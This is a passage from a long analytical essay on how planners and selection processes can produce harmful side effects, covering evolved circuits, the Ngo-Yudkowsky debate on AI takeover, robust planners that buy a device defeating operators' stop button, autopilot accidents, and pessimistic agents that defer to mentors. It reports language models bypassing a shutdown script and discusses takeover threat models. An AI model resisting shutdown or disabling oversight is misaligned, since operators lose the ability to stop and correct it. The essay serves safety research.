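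Some other circuits in the same line of work needed the oscilloscope that was supposed only to observe them, because it gave them an electrical path to ground, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but they worked again after a reload, whether or not the iron was on. The iron was therefore not necessary for a good score, and the circuits' sensitivity to it may have been an accident. The radio signals, by contrast, directly raised the scores of the circuits that picked them up.

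These experiments show that selection can favour something without representing it. Because the algorithms had no planning model, the experiments do not show how often a planner will benefit from something its model omits. The results can also depend on the particular components used. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

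### Designs selected only in simulation

A search run entirely in a simulator could not have produced the evolved radio unless someone had simulated the neighbouring computers. As Bird and Layzell note, whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each part of the environment affects the device, and this limits the possible interactions in advance. One of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance that the experimenters expected to find in the physical circuit.

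If a planner works only from a fixed simulator, and a dead alarm raises output for a reason the simulator omits, that benefit cannot make the planner favour any plan. This rules out selection by real results, but the other two sources of correlation remain because they work through quantities the simulator includes, such as power use and stoppages.

This protection ends once real results influence the choice. A company might generate a hundred plans in a simulator, try each at the plant for a week and keep the best. Or it might refit the simulator to the plant's records every night. In both cases the planner's variables and search procedure can stay the same.

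### Short-sighted learners and a longer contest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a software version of this situation in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers want. They asked whether a learner that ignores such effects might still come to benefit from them if another process selects among learners.

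In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now but raises it by one point at the next step. The learner is trained only on its immediate reward, so it ought to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always does. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each one was still optimising only its immediate reward.

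The effect appeared even when the outer process compared the learners after every step, so it does not depend on judging them over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it arises because a learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a step ago, and so is now collecting the benefit. The outer process copies the highest-scoring learners, many of which are cooperators. Q-learning produced similar behaviour without any outer process. In three of five runs, a learner that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

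The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with small populations and frequent comparisons, cooperation still reached up to 20%. In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users and their interests faster. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

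The plant could have the same structure. Each site's planner plans one day ahead and has no alarm in its model, while head office copies the settings of the most productive sites to the least productive. An auditor who examined every planner would find nothing that favours a dead alarm, because the selection happens at head office. The share of remaining plans that are harmful also depends on when the auditor arrives. With the survival rates given earlier, it is 11% after two reviews and 57% after eight. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that if selection never stops because an AI system keeps learning after deployment, a prediction about that system has to specify a time.

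### The case for accident

A plant has thousands of physical connections that no model includes, and most of them make no difference to output. If the model's writer knew nothing about the alarm's wiring and no real results reach the planner, the choice of plan is statistically independent of the wiring. In that case, if nothing else about a good plan makes it more likely to affect the line, the best plan is no more dangerous than a random one.

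Marklund and colleagues call a policy uninformed if it carries no information about the environment or about what people want, and they regard such policies as useless but benign. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, and a coding agent that makes random changes to the grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. They hold that catastrophe requires competence, and their theorem assumes an agent that chooses the best policy for its objective in the true environment.

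An incomplete planning model violates that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The model may represent output in detail but omit the alarm, and the planner can then use its information about output to find and draw on the power that the alarm needs. The argument from ignorance is therefore strong when the alarm has its own supply but weak when it shares a circuit with the machinery.

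Selection can also favour oversight. If plants without alarms burn down, a company that keeps its most productive plans will discard the ones that disable alarms. In the example of the 1,000 plans, if the harmful plans score one standard deviation lower than the others, only about one in 800 of the plans that score above 3 is harmful. Whether selection favours alarms depends on how long the company waits before it judges a plan. If fires happen once a decade and reviews happen every month, the results will mostly reflect the stoppages that alarms cause and seldom the fires they prevent.

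Accidental effects can still be serious, because even a small risk per plan adds up over many plans. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which "may still occur incidentally". Breaking a correlation or searching less hard reduces a selected effect, but guarding against an accidental one requires protecting the alarm directly.

### Changing the real link

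The cause of a high rate of dead alarms is hard to establish by inspecting plans, but an experiment can separate the possibilities. The experimenters need a test plant in which they can change how the alarm affects output:

1. They fix the planning model, the candidate plans and the rule for keeping or discarding plans.
2. They run the whole process in a plant where alarms reduce output, because operators respond to them by stopping the machinery.
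3. They run it again with a standby machine that makes up the lost production. The same plans still disable the alarm, but doing so no longer raises output.
4. They compare the plans that each run ends up with.

If the chosen plans differ by more than chance, the real link between the alarm and output influenced the choice. With the survival rates in the company example, 57% of the plans remaining after the first run would be harmful. In the second run, all plans would have the same chance of survival, so the harmful share would stay at about 5%.

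If the chosen plans are the same, selection by real results does not explain the harm. The experimenters then have to compare the rate of harm among the chosen plans with the rate among all candidates. Equal rates indicate an accident. A higher rate among the chosen plans means the harm accompanies something the model scores highly, such as heavy use of power. The harm is still a selected effect under the definition, but the planner would choose the same plans even if disabling the alarm brought no benefit.

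Holding the model fixed can also hide part of the effect. If an engineer estimated the model's stoppage figures from the plant's records, those figures already reflect the old link between alarms and output. The experimenters should therefore repeat the comparison, refitting the model to each version of the plant.

Thompson ran something close to this test when he moved his final population of circuits to a different region of the same chip. The bit strings stayed the same, but the physical details of the silicon changed. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its performance, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. The physical details of the original region had evidently influenced which circuit performed best there. Since the move changed all of those details at once,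 we can't tell from this test which ones were responsible.

A convincing result for a plant would require many runs. If the true rate of harm is 5%, a set of 20 independently chosen plans will contain three or more harmful ones about 7.5% of the time by chance.

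## Whether ambitious plans are dangerous whoever writes them

The high setting cuts the alarm line because of how one plant is wired. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much more general claim. They expect that if a plan achieves something difficult enough, it will harm people no matter what kind of system produced it, because the danger comes from what the plan has to do.

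### The hypothetical planner

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this claim on Discord in September 2021. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, asked about a system that writes plans for people to read but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email.

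Ngo then described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Because the situation can be imaginary, he thought this planner differed from an agent trying to achieve goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous. But he said that if someone gives it the real world as its "hypothetical" situation, it becomes the dangerous system without any internal change. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, expected readers to object that the planner only describes plans, while the agent executes them. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the agent.

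He also asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and the time machine will emit the nanomachines' design without wanting anything.

Every PDDL planner is a hypothetical planner in Ngo's sense. It solves the problem in the file it receives, and its search doesn't depend on whether the file describes a real building. Yudkowsky's one line of code would be a script that sends the finished plan to a controller. Adding that line can end causal confinement without changing the planner or its model. It doesn't make every planner dangerous, though, since a chess engine connected to a robot arm only moves chess pieces.

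### A plan drawn at random

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay by Rob Bensinger, leaves the planner out altogether. Its example of a very hard goal is fast whole-brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces the working of a human brain at high speed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone draws a plan at random from all the plans that one could write in some existing formal language, weighted by length.
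2. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve fast whole-brain emulation.
3. Succeeding at something so hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
4. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost regardless of the goal.
5. Human bodies, and the food, water, air and sunlight that people need, are resources. People are also potential threats, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan.
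6. Carrying out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but thinks that the vast majority are not. He suggests that this seems counterintuitive because humans wrote nearly all the impressive plans we know, and humans share much the same values and ways of thinking. To apply this to AI, he adds the premise that current machine learning is on track to produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

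Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, reconstructs a similar argument in a lightly fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because specifying human values takes far more information than specifying how to pursue a goal effectively. Wentworth thinks the hard part is finding even one plan that both works and is good for people, and that many people instead imagine asking an AI for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

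### Applying the argument to a limited model

Premise 2 says that the plan works in the real world. A planner with a limited formal model guarantees only that its plan works in the model. Let M mean that a plan reaches the goal in the model, W that it reaches the goal in the world, and D that it does serious harm. Then

P(D | M) = P(W | M) · P(D | M, W) + P(not W | M) · P(D | M, not W)

Suppose that 95% of the plans that really work are harmful, as are 5% of those that fail. If the model is so poor that only 1% of its successful plans work in reality, about 6% of them are harmful. If 90% of them work, about 86% are harmful. The random-plan argument therefore says little about a planner whose ambitious plans nearly always fail, and becomes more relevant as the model's fidelity improves. (Failed attempts at something ambitious may also be more harmful than these figures assume.)

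Premise 1 fits such a planner even less well. The coffee robot has eight possible actions: six moves between rooms, one for getting coffee and one for delivering it. They form 4,096 sequences of four actions, and only one, the plan that fetches the coffee, achieves the goal. This vocabulary cannot express "build a computer", whereas an existing formal language such as Python can express almost anything. Planners also return the first working plan they find or the one with the highest score, rather than choosing at random from the plans that work. The share of harmful plans among the highest-scoring ones depends on how harm and score are related among the candidates.

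Premises 3 to 5 hold up better because they concern the world, not how the plan was chosen. If emulating a brain takes a vast amount of electricity, any successful plan must obtain it, and people may lose that electricity even if the planning model represents neither people nor electricity. Premise 4 is also true of the world, but a planner can add resource-gathering steps to improve reliability only if its model gives it some reason to.

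If a limited planner's plan would achieve something extremely hard, people should expect it to have very large effects, and representational confinement is no evidence that those effects won't harm them. Bensinger's argument does not establish that limited planners will produce such plans.

### What the sample would contain

Commenters on Bensinger's essay have asked whether the conclusion follows even for plans that work. Suppose each additional bit halves a plan's chance of being drawn, and a resource-gathering step takes 20 bits to write. Adding the step makes the plan about a million times less likely to be drawn. If the plan already had a 10% chance of success, the step can raise that at most tenfold, so a successful draw is still much more likely to be the shorter plan.

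The calculation changes if there are a great many ways to write a harmful step, because their chances add up. It also changes if the shorter plan can't succeed at all, because then only the longer plans remain in the sample. Premise 4 alone doesn't settle which case applies to whole-brain emulation, because that also depends on how many safe and harmful plans there are of each length.

Another commenter expects a typical short plan to amount to "run this strange program on your computers and do what it says". The program would be a powerful AI, so the commenter considers it nearly circular to argue that random plans are dangerous because they build dangerous AI. The reply is that this only explains how the plan does harm, and that people who carry it out will still be harmed. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it also means that much of the danger comes from a second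 system that the plan starts. A planner whose actions can't build or start such a system can't cause harm in this way.

Critics also dispute applying the argument about random plans to machine learning. Training does not draw at random from all the networks that perform well, and systems trained on human writing may pick up human ways of planning. Defenders answer that these systems will still differ from people more than people differ from one another. The plans open to a symbolic planner depend on who wrote its action descriptions, and an engineer who writes them by hand excludes nearly all of Bensinger's plans without thinking about it.

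### Chess, theorems and companies

Ngo replied to Raemon by replacing "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks. These ranged from beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem and solving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet it clearly fails for chess. Ngo granted that it might work for taking over the galaxy and asked what makes curing cancer more like that than like winning at chess.

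A commenter called DaemonicSigil suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Playing chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a company is hard and not isolated. Ngo accepted this, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

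Others answered that even playing chess is an unsafe task to give a sufficiently powerful optimiser, which might drug the grandmaster to win. Ngo replied that everyone agrees arbitrarily powerful optimisers are dangerous. He wanted to know whether the first AI able to do a useful task would have to be like that.

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares uses chess as a small example of this correlation. He writes that a program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards the states it needs. Critics reply that the program optimises only over the board, so its skill is not evidence that it will protect its power supply. They add that an AI doing research could be similarly limited if its designers select its outputs for scientific value and not for their effects on the world.

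In the discussion of Raemon's post, Garrett Baker gave two conditions for using a narrow AI safely. The environment it models must be small enough for people to state their goal accurately, and the AI must be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. His alternative is to verify that the AI's proposed actions will have no disastrous consequences.

The plant planner meets both of Baker's conditions and still cuts the alarm line, so the conditions do not ensure causal confinement.

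### Short plans and capable executors

Ngo suggested training a planner to output only a short, high-level description, hoping that most of it would help the people carrying it out and little would work against them. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily build an agent that safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, one that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that if people could follow a short plan, someone has to explain why they hadn't already thought of it. If finding the plan required working out the interactions of many complicated things, he considered that work dangerous, however short the plan.

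Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky said that a designer of nanosystems that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. A formal planner with no people in its model spends no time on manipulating or killing them. Yudkowsky did not rule out a nanoengineer that never learns enough to see the big picture containing humans. He called it one of the more plausible miracles that one could specify in advance, but he did not expect it to happen.

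A short plan can still be harmful. "Use the high setting" conveys one bit, the choice between two settings, but following it makes the machinery cut the alarm line.

Soares doubts that anyone could write out a full plan for a really hard task. In a comment on Raemon's post, he imagines a biologist trying to write down in advance what to do after every possible experimental result. With ten possible results per experiment and twenty experiments in a row, the plan would need 10²⁰ branches. A biologist who waits for each result has to interpret only twenty. Soares concludes that an AI asked for such a plan can respond in four ways:

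- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It returns a plan that includes running a reasoning system while the work is under way.
- It asks for observations as they arrive and returns one action at a time.

The first two are useless. In the third case, people have to make the reasoning system safe, and in the fourth, they have to make the AI itself safe. A complete policy for the coffee robot avoids this problem because it has only twelve states to cover. Soares concedes that finding a cancer cure might not require a reasoner either, if enough fast trial and error would work.

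Other commenters tested the idea by asking whether a perfect chess book could enable a beginner to beat Magnus Carlsen. One was confident that Carlsen would win easily, because the beginner would still calculate slowly and make blunders. Another thought that the book might teach a hundred new concepts that make good moves much easier to see. They disagreed about how much of the necessary skill a plan can give to whoever carries it out.

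### Plans that people read before acting

One objection to separating planning from execution is that it merely makes people part of the machinery that executes the plan. The opposing view rests on a difference between two scores that a planner might maximise:

E[ paperclips | do(carry out π) ] and E[ paperclips | do(show π to the operators) ]

In the first case, a plan might begin "Step 1: persuade the operator that paperclips are the best thing ever", and the operator can read that line and stop. In the second case, the text itself persuades the operator, so reading it may be enough to cause harm.

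Defenders of the objection reply that the two scores won't stay separate for long. Operators will reject openly manipulative plans and correct the system, so it will come to produce plans that they approve. In the 2021 debate, Ngo anticipated a similar reply, that feedback on plans may teach a system to produce plans that get good feedback rather than plans that are good.

This reply depends on whether readers' reactions influence the planner. A planner can't choose wording for its effect on the reader if it calculates its score from a fixed model in which nobody reads the plan. But if the company keeps whichever planners or models produce the most popular plans, it restores the second score from outside. Separation also helps only if the operators can recognise a harmful plan, and they couldn't learn about the alarm line from the instruction "use the high setting".

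### How hard the goal is and who does the work

Much of the disagreement depends on what people need AI to do. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that humanity can't just limit itself to solving safe, weak problems. He thinks the first developers of advanced AI will have to use it for something drastic enough to stop others from building a dangerous version. Ngo hopes AI can do valuable research beyond human ability before it is general enough to take over the world. If Ngo is right, people may never need the plans for which Bensinger's argument is strongest.

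The answer also depends on how much a plan adds to what its executor could do alone. One could measure this by comparing the executor's chance of success with the plan, p₁, to its chance when told only the goal, p₀. The plan then contributes log₂(p₁/p₀) bits. If a beginner would beat Magnus Carlsen once in a million games unaided and half the time with the book, the book contributes about 19 bits. The instruction "Go save the world" contributes none, because it only states the goal. If a powerful AI agent receives that instruction and does something terrible, the danger didn't come from the planner.

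One commenter on these arguments points out that AI systems have now proved the Riemann hypothesis, the third task on Ngo's list, and as far as anyone can tell they attempted nothing like a takeover. So a task can be very hard for humans without being dangerous. This counts against the broadest reading of the argument, but Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that a superhuman theorem prover might plausibly work without being an agent. A proof also needs almost nothing from its executor, since a computer can check it line by line. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as founding companies or curing diseases.

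Agents that act in less isolated settings mostly take Soares's fourth route. The coding agents that play ARC-AGI-3 drop a plan as soon as an observation contradicts it, and the travel planner leaves every booking to a language model. In these systems the executor makes many of the choices that matter, so a plan that looks harmless provides little assurance.

In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, models given the same maths problems differed widely in how often they bypassed the shutdown script. This is some evidence against the view that the danger lies in the task.

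## Planning against disturbances as resistance to interruption

Pumps in real plants sometimes stop, and a planner that ignores this will produce poor plans. Engineers therefore model such events as disturbances, which are events the planner does not choose and that push the system off its intended course. A planner that prepares for disturbances can end up resisting its operators, because the model may not distinguish someone pressing a stop button from a breakdown.

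### Planning for bad outcomes

An ordinary MDP planner maximises the average score, so it will accept a rare disaster if the usual result is good enough. Robust planning looks at the worst case instead. Let W be a stated set of disturbances, and V(π, w) the score of plan π when disturbance w occurs. The robust planner looks for

max over π of [ min over w in W of V(π, w) ]

This formula contains no probabilities, so an unlikely disturbance in W counts as much as a common one. W can also cover errors in the model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes how Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui constructed policies in 2005 that do as well as possible in the worst case when an MDP's transition probabilities may be wrong by up to a given tolerance.

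Risk-averse planning is less extreme. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(π) = (1/α) · ∫₀^α q_u(π) du

Here q_u(π) is the score that marks off the worst fraction u of the plan's outcomes. With α = 1, this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

### The price of a restart device

Suppose plan A yields 100 if the pump keeps running and 0 if it stops, which happens in 10% of runs. Plan B adds a device that restarts the pump whenever it stops. The device lowers the yield by 12, so plan B always yields 88. For a planner that averages the worst 20% of outcomes, plan A is worth 50, because the pump stops in half of those runs.

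| What the planner maximises | Plan A | Plan B | Choice | Highest price worth paying for the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all outcomes | 90 | 88 | A | 10 |
| Average over the worst 20% | 50 | 88 | B | 50 |
| Worst case | 0 | 88 | B | 100 |

With the device, a run yields 100 minus the price, so each planner buys it whenever that beats its value for plan A. The expected-value planner turns the device down at 12 but would buy it at 9. If the pump stops with probability p, and α is at least p, the highest price is 100 · p/α. Risk aversion therefore multiplies a willingness to pay that exists without it, by a factor of five in this case. (A spare pump would appeal to these planners for the same reason.)

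### Who stopped the pump

Now suppose that nine in ten of the stops are recorded in the plant's log as operators pressing the stop button. The engineer who wrote the model counted the stops without asking what caused them, so the model includes a pump that stops in 10% of runs but no button or operators. The device restarts the pump even after an operator presses the button, so a planner that chooses plan B makes the button useless.

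If each press by the operators prevents a leak that would reduce the yield by 500, plan B actually averages 88 − 0.09 × 500 = 43, while plan A still averages 90. The worst-case planner chose plan B because its calculated yield never fell below 88, but plan B yields −412 in the runs with a leak.

This model has no variable labelled "shutdown" or "operator", so the weak version of representational confinement holds. The strong version fails for operators' requests, because when a pump stops, there is a 90% chance that someone has pressed the button. The reassuring argument about chess engines does not apply here, since the model represents shutdown through a failure rate that does not appear to concern it.

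Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar but more general argument about agents that regard their goal as settled. If being overridden brings an expected loss, the chance of an override lowers the expected value of almost any such goal. This doesn't require risk aversion, just as the expected-value planner will pay up to 10 for the device without it. Clark adds that the agent has an incentive to resist only if it can make an override less likely in a way that leaves it better off overall. Clark has in mind agents that can reason about their own goals and about the people who might revoke those goals, whereas the pump planner needs only a figure for how often the pump stops.

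### Controllers that undo a correction

Simple control loops can resist people without any planning. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used one family of algorithms, known as PID. Its most common form is

u(t) = k_p · e(t) + k_i · ∫ e(τ) dτ

where e is the gap between the desired value and the measured one, u is the command, such as how far to open a valve, and k_p and k_i are constants. The integral keeps changing for as long as there is a gap. If the command and the gap both settle at constant values, the gap must therefore be zero. Åström and Murray call this "the magic of integral action" and note that the proof doesn't assume a linear process. It also makes no difference who or what caused the gap.

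Suppose a controller has to keep a flow at 50 litres per second. An operator, worried about a tank, partly closes a hand valve, which cuts the flow to 40. The controller opens its own valve until the flow is back to 50. If the operator closes the hand valve so far that the controller cannot restore the flow, the controller's integral term keeps growing. With k_i = 0.1 and a gap of 10 litres per second, it adds 60 percentage points to the valve command in a minute. This growth, which engineers call windup, leaves the controller's valve wide open, so the flow overshoots when the operator reopens the hand valve.

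The usual remedy is to signal to the controller that a person has taken over. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that follows the operator's setting in manual mode, so that its output does not jump when automatic control resumes. The PID block in MathWorks's engineering software has a tracking mode and an extra input for the signal it should follow. These features help only when the operator uses the manual mode, because turning a hand valve does not signal the takeover to the controller.

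An autopilot counteracted its crew's inputs in a similar way on 26 April 1994. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying a night approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon its landing and climb. He then engaged the autopilot in this mode while pushing the control wheel forward to descend. His push moved the elevator, a control surface on the tail. The autopilot compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, which is about three times as large, until it reached its nose-up limit. He pushed harder, which masked the growing imbalance. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

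Japan's Accident Investigation Commission attributed the stabiliser's movement to this continued pushing, which the captain had ordered, and found that the crew had continued the approach unaware of the problem. A push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode, and the flight manual warned that the autopilot would move the stabiliser against a pilot who opposed it. According to the FAA, the design rested on the assumption that crews would not keep pushing against an engaged autopilot. In June 1993, Airbus had issued a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet, but it only recommended the change, and the airline had put it off.

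The Boeing 737 MAX had a different fault with a similar result. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor was wrong, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with a trim switch on the control wheel. But the FAA (2020) found that releasing this switch reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, cites flight data from the first crash that show more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in six minutes. The crew countered every one, although the last few only partly.

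MCAS was a fixed rule, not a planner, and nobody had designed it to withstand disturbances. It could not treat the pilots' twenty corrections in a row as evidence that the sensor might be wrong, and Boeing's changes did not add that ability. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once per high reading, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft. The last change limits how much the software can reduce the pilots' control, whatever the sensor readings are.

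The NTSB also criticised the assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and respond at once. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. On the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain had disconnected the electric trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again, and the crew landed safely.

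Servers also have software that restarts stopped programs, such as systemd on most Linux systems. A service stays off if an administrator stops it through systemd, but if the administrator kills the process directly, systemd will restart any service set to restart in all cases. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, similarly replaces a deleted copy of a program for as long as its settings specify the original number of copies. In both systems, people can reliably stop a program only through a channel that the restarting software recognises.

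### Robots that yield, and robots that learn

A robot arm working beside people has to respond when someone pushes it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the traditional options. The arm can resist the push, go limp and let the person guide it, or behave like a spring attached to its planned path. The last option is called impedance control. A simple version sets the motor torque at each joint to

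K · (q_R − q) + B · (q̇_R − q̇)

where q is the joint's position, q_R is its planned position, the dots denote speeds, and K and B set the stiffness and damping. A person can move the arm, which makes it safer to be near, but it goes back to the old path as soon as the person lets go.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that this wastes information, because people usually push a robot when it is doing something wrong. In their example, a robot carries a mug so high that it would break if it fell. Someone who pushes a spring-like arm down towards the table has to keep pushing until the task is over. Their robot treats the push as evidence about its objective. It works out what path the person seems to want, and updates the weights θ that it gives to features of a path, such as closeness to the table:

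θ_new = θ_old + α · [ Φ(path the person seems to want) − Φ(planned path) ]

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α here sets the size of the update. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried both kinds of arm. They had to make the robot keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues found that people pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time, and that it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the spring-like arm. They did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable.

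Pushes are imprecise, and someone who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident. Losey and colleagues therefore let each push change only the weight of the feature it most likely concerned. The designer must also supply the features in advance. If someone pushes the arm away because a child is coming, and no feature describes children, the robot will learn the wrong thing from the push.

In the pump example, treating a stop as information can remove the planner's reason to buy the device. Suppose the planner has learned that a run yields −400 if the pump keeps going after an operator presses the button. The device gains 100 in the 1% of runs with a real fault but loses 400 in the 9% with a button press. The average result is a loss of 35, so an expected-value planner would refuse the device even if it were free. A worst-case planner would also refuse it, because the worst outcome is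 −400 with the device and 0 without it. Clark likewise exempts agents that are unsure of their goals, because they may prefer to defer to people if their uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational.

### Taking operators out of the disturbance set

A simpler remedy is to leave button presses out of the disturbances the planner counts. With only faults counted, the pump stops in 1% of runs, so plan A averages 99 overall and 95 over the worst 20%. At a price of 12, planners that use either average now choose plan A. The worst-case planner still buys the device, because a stop remains possible and this planner ignores how likely it is. The planner that uses the overall average would also buy the device at a price below 1, and the one that uses the worst 20% would buy it below 5. Leaving out button presses therefore weakens the incentive to buy the device but doesn't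 ensure that the button keeps working, since a device bought for real faults will also restart the pump after a press.

A better device would stay off after a press. An engineer can wire the button directly to the device so that no plan can change the connection. The planner then needs no information about it. Industrial plants go further by using separate safety systems to stop machinery.

Leaving operators' stops out of the model also requires a log that shows who caused each stop. Operators may pull a breaker, shut a valve or phone a colleague instead of pressing the stop button, and the log may record any of these as a fault. If the engineer instead models button presses as a separate event, the planner has a new incentive to prevent them unless the scoring makes it indifferent to them, as in Holtman's design.

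Most of these remedies therefore need some representation of the operator, even if only a single bit that is 1 when a person has taken over. Compliant control is an exception. A spring-like arm, or an autopilot that disconnects when someone pushes hard enough, responds to a force without any model of who applied it. But such systems also yield to a falling box or an accidental knock.

### Pessimism that makes an agent defer

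Worst-case planning can also make an agent more willing to hand over control. Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that considers many models of the world and updates its belief in each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, and then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them:

max over π of [ min over models ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

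This has the same form as the formula for robust planning, but M_β includes models in which something that has never happened before leads to disaster. The agent can also let a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, choose its action. It does so if every policy's worst-case value is zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do better.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the one to cause an unprecedented event E. Take E to be the installation of a device that defeats a stop button:

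1. Some model agrees with the true world until E happens, but predicts zero reward forever afterwards.
2. As long as E has not happened, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the true one, so experience cannot rule it out.
3. If β is high enough, M_β includes this model, and any policy that causes E next has a worst case of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses something else or hands over to the mentor.

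The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c_E is the disaster model's initial weight relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, the agent needs β = 0.9999 for a guarantee of 90%. Nobody has to define E or recognise it as bad, although a computer must be able to detect it within the limits set for the agent's models. Meanwhile, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of handing over falls towards zero.

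The worst-case pump planner bought the restart device because it removed the only danger in the planner's disturbance set. Cohen and Hutter's agent would also consider that the device might be a danger. But the theorem covers only new events, so if the mentor has installed restart devices before, it offers no protection against the agent installing another. The theorem also limits what the agent does, but not how it reacts to the prospect of being stopped. If nobody has ever stopped the agent, some of its models may predict zero reward after a stop, and pessimism would then give the agent a reason to prevent a stop by familiar means, such as keeping a door locked.

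*Safety cases for Pessimism* points out that a pessimistic agent cannot act at all if every action might plausibly end badly, so it needs evidence that some actions are fine, which a mentor can provide. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as intractable except with very simple classes of models. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has no mentor but may abstain, for a reward of zero, instead of acting. Abstaining would work for the pump only if a stopped pump is safe.

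*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that they could be as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make it defer to a mentor. Mentors also take over at random to explore, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

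Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Their bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's because it does not depend on the environment's complexity. The handover to the mentor is a rule in the surrounding program, so the planner does not have to prefer it.

### Language models that knew about the shutdown

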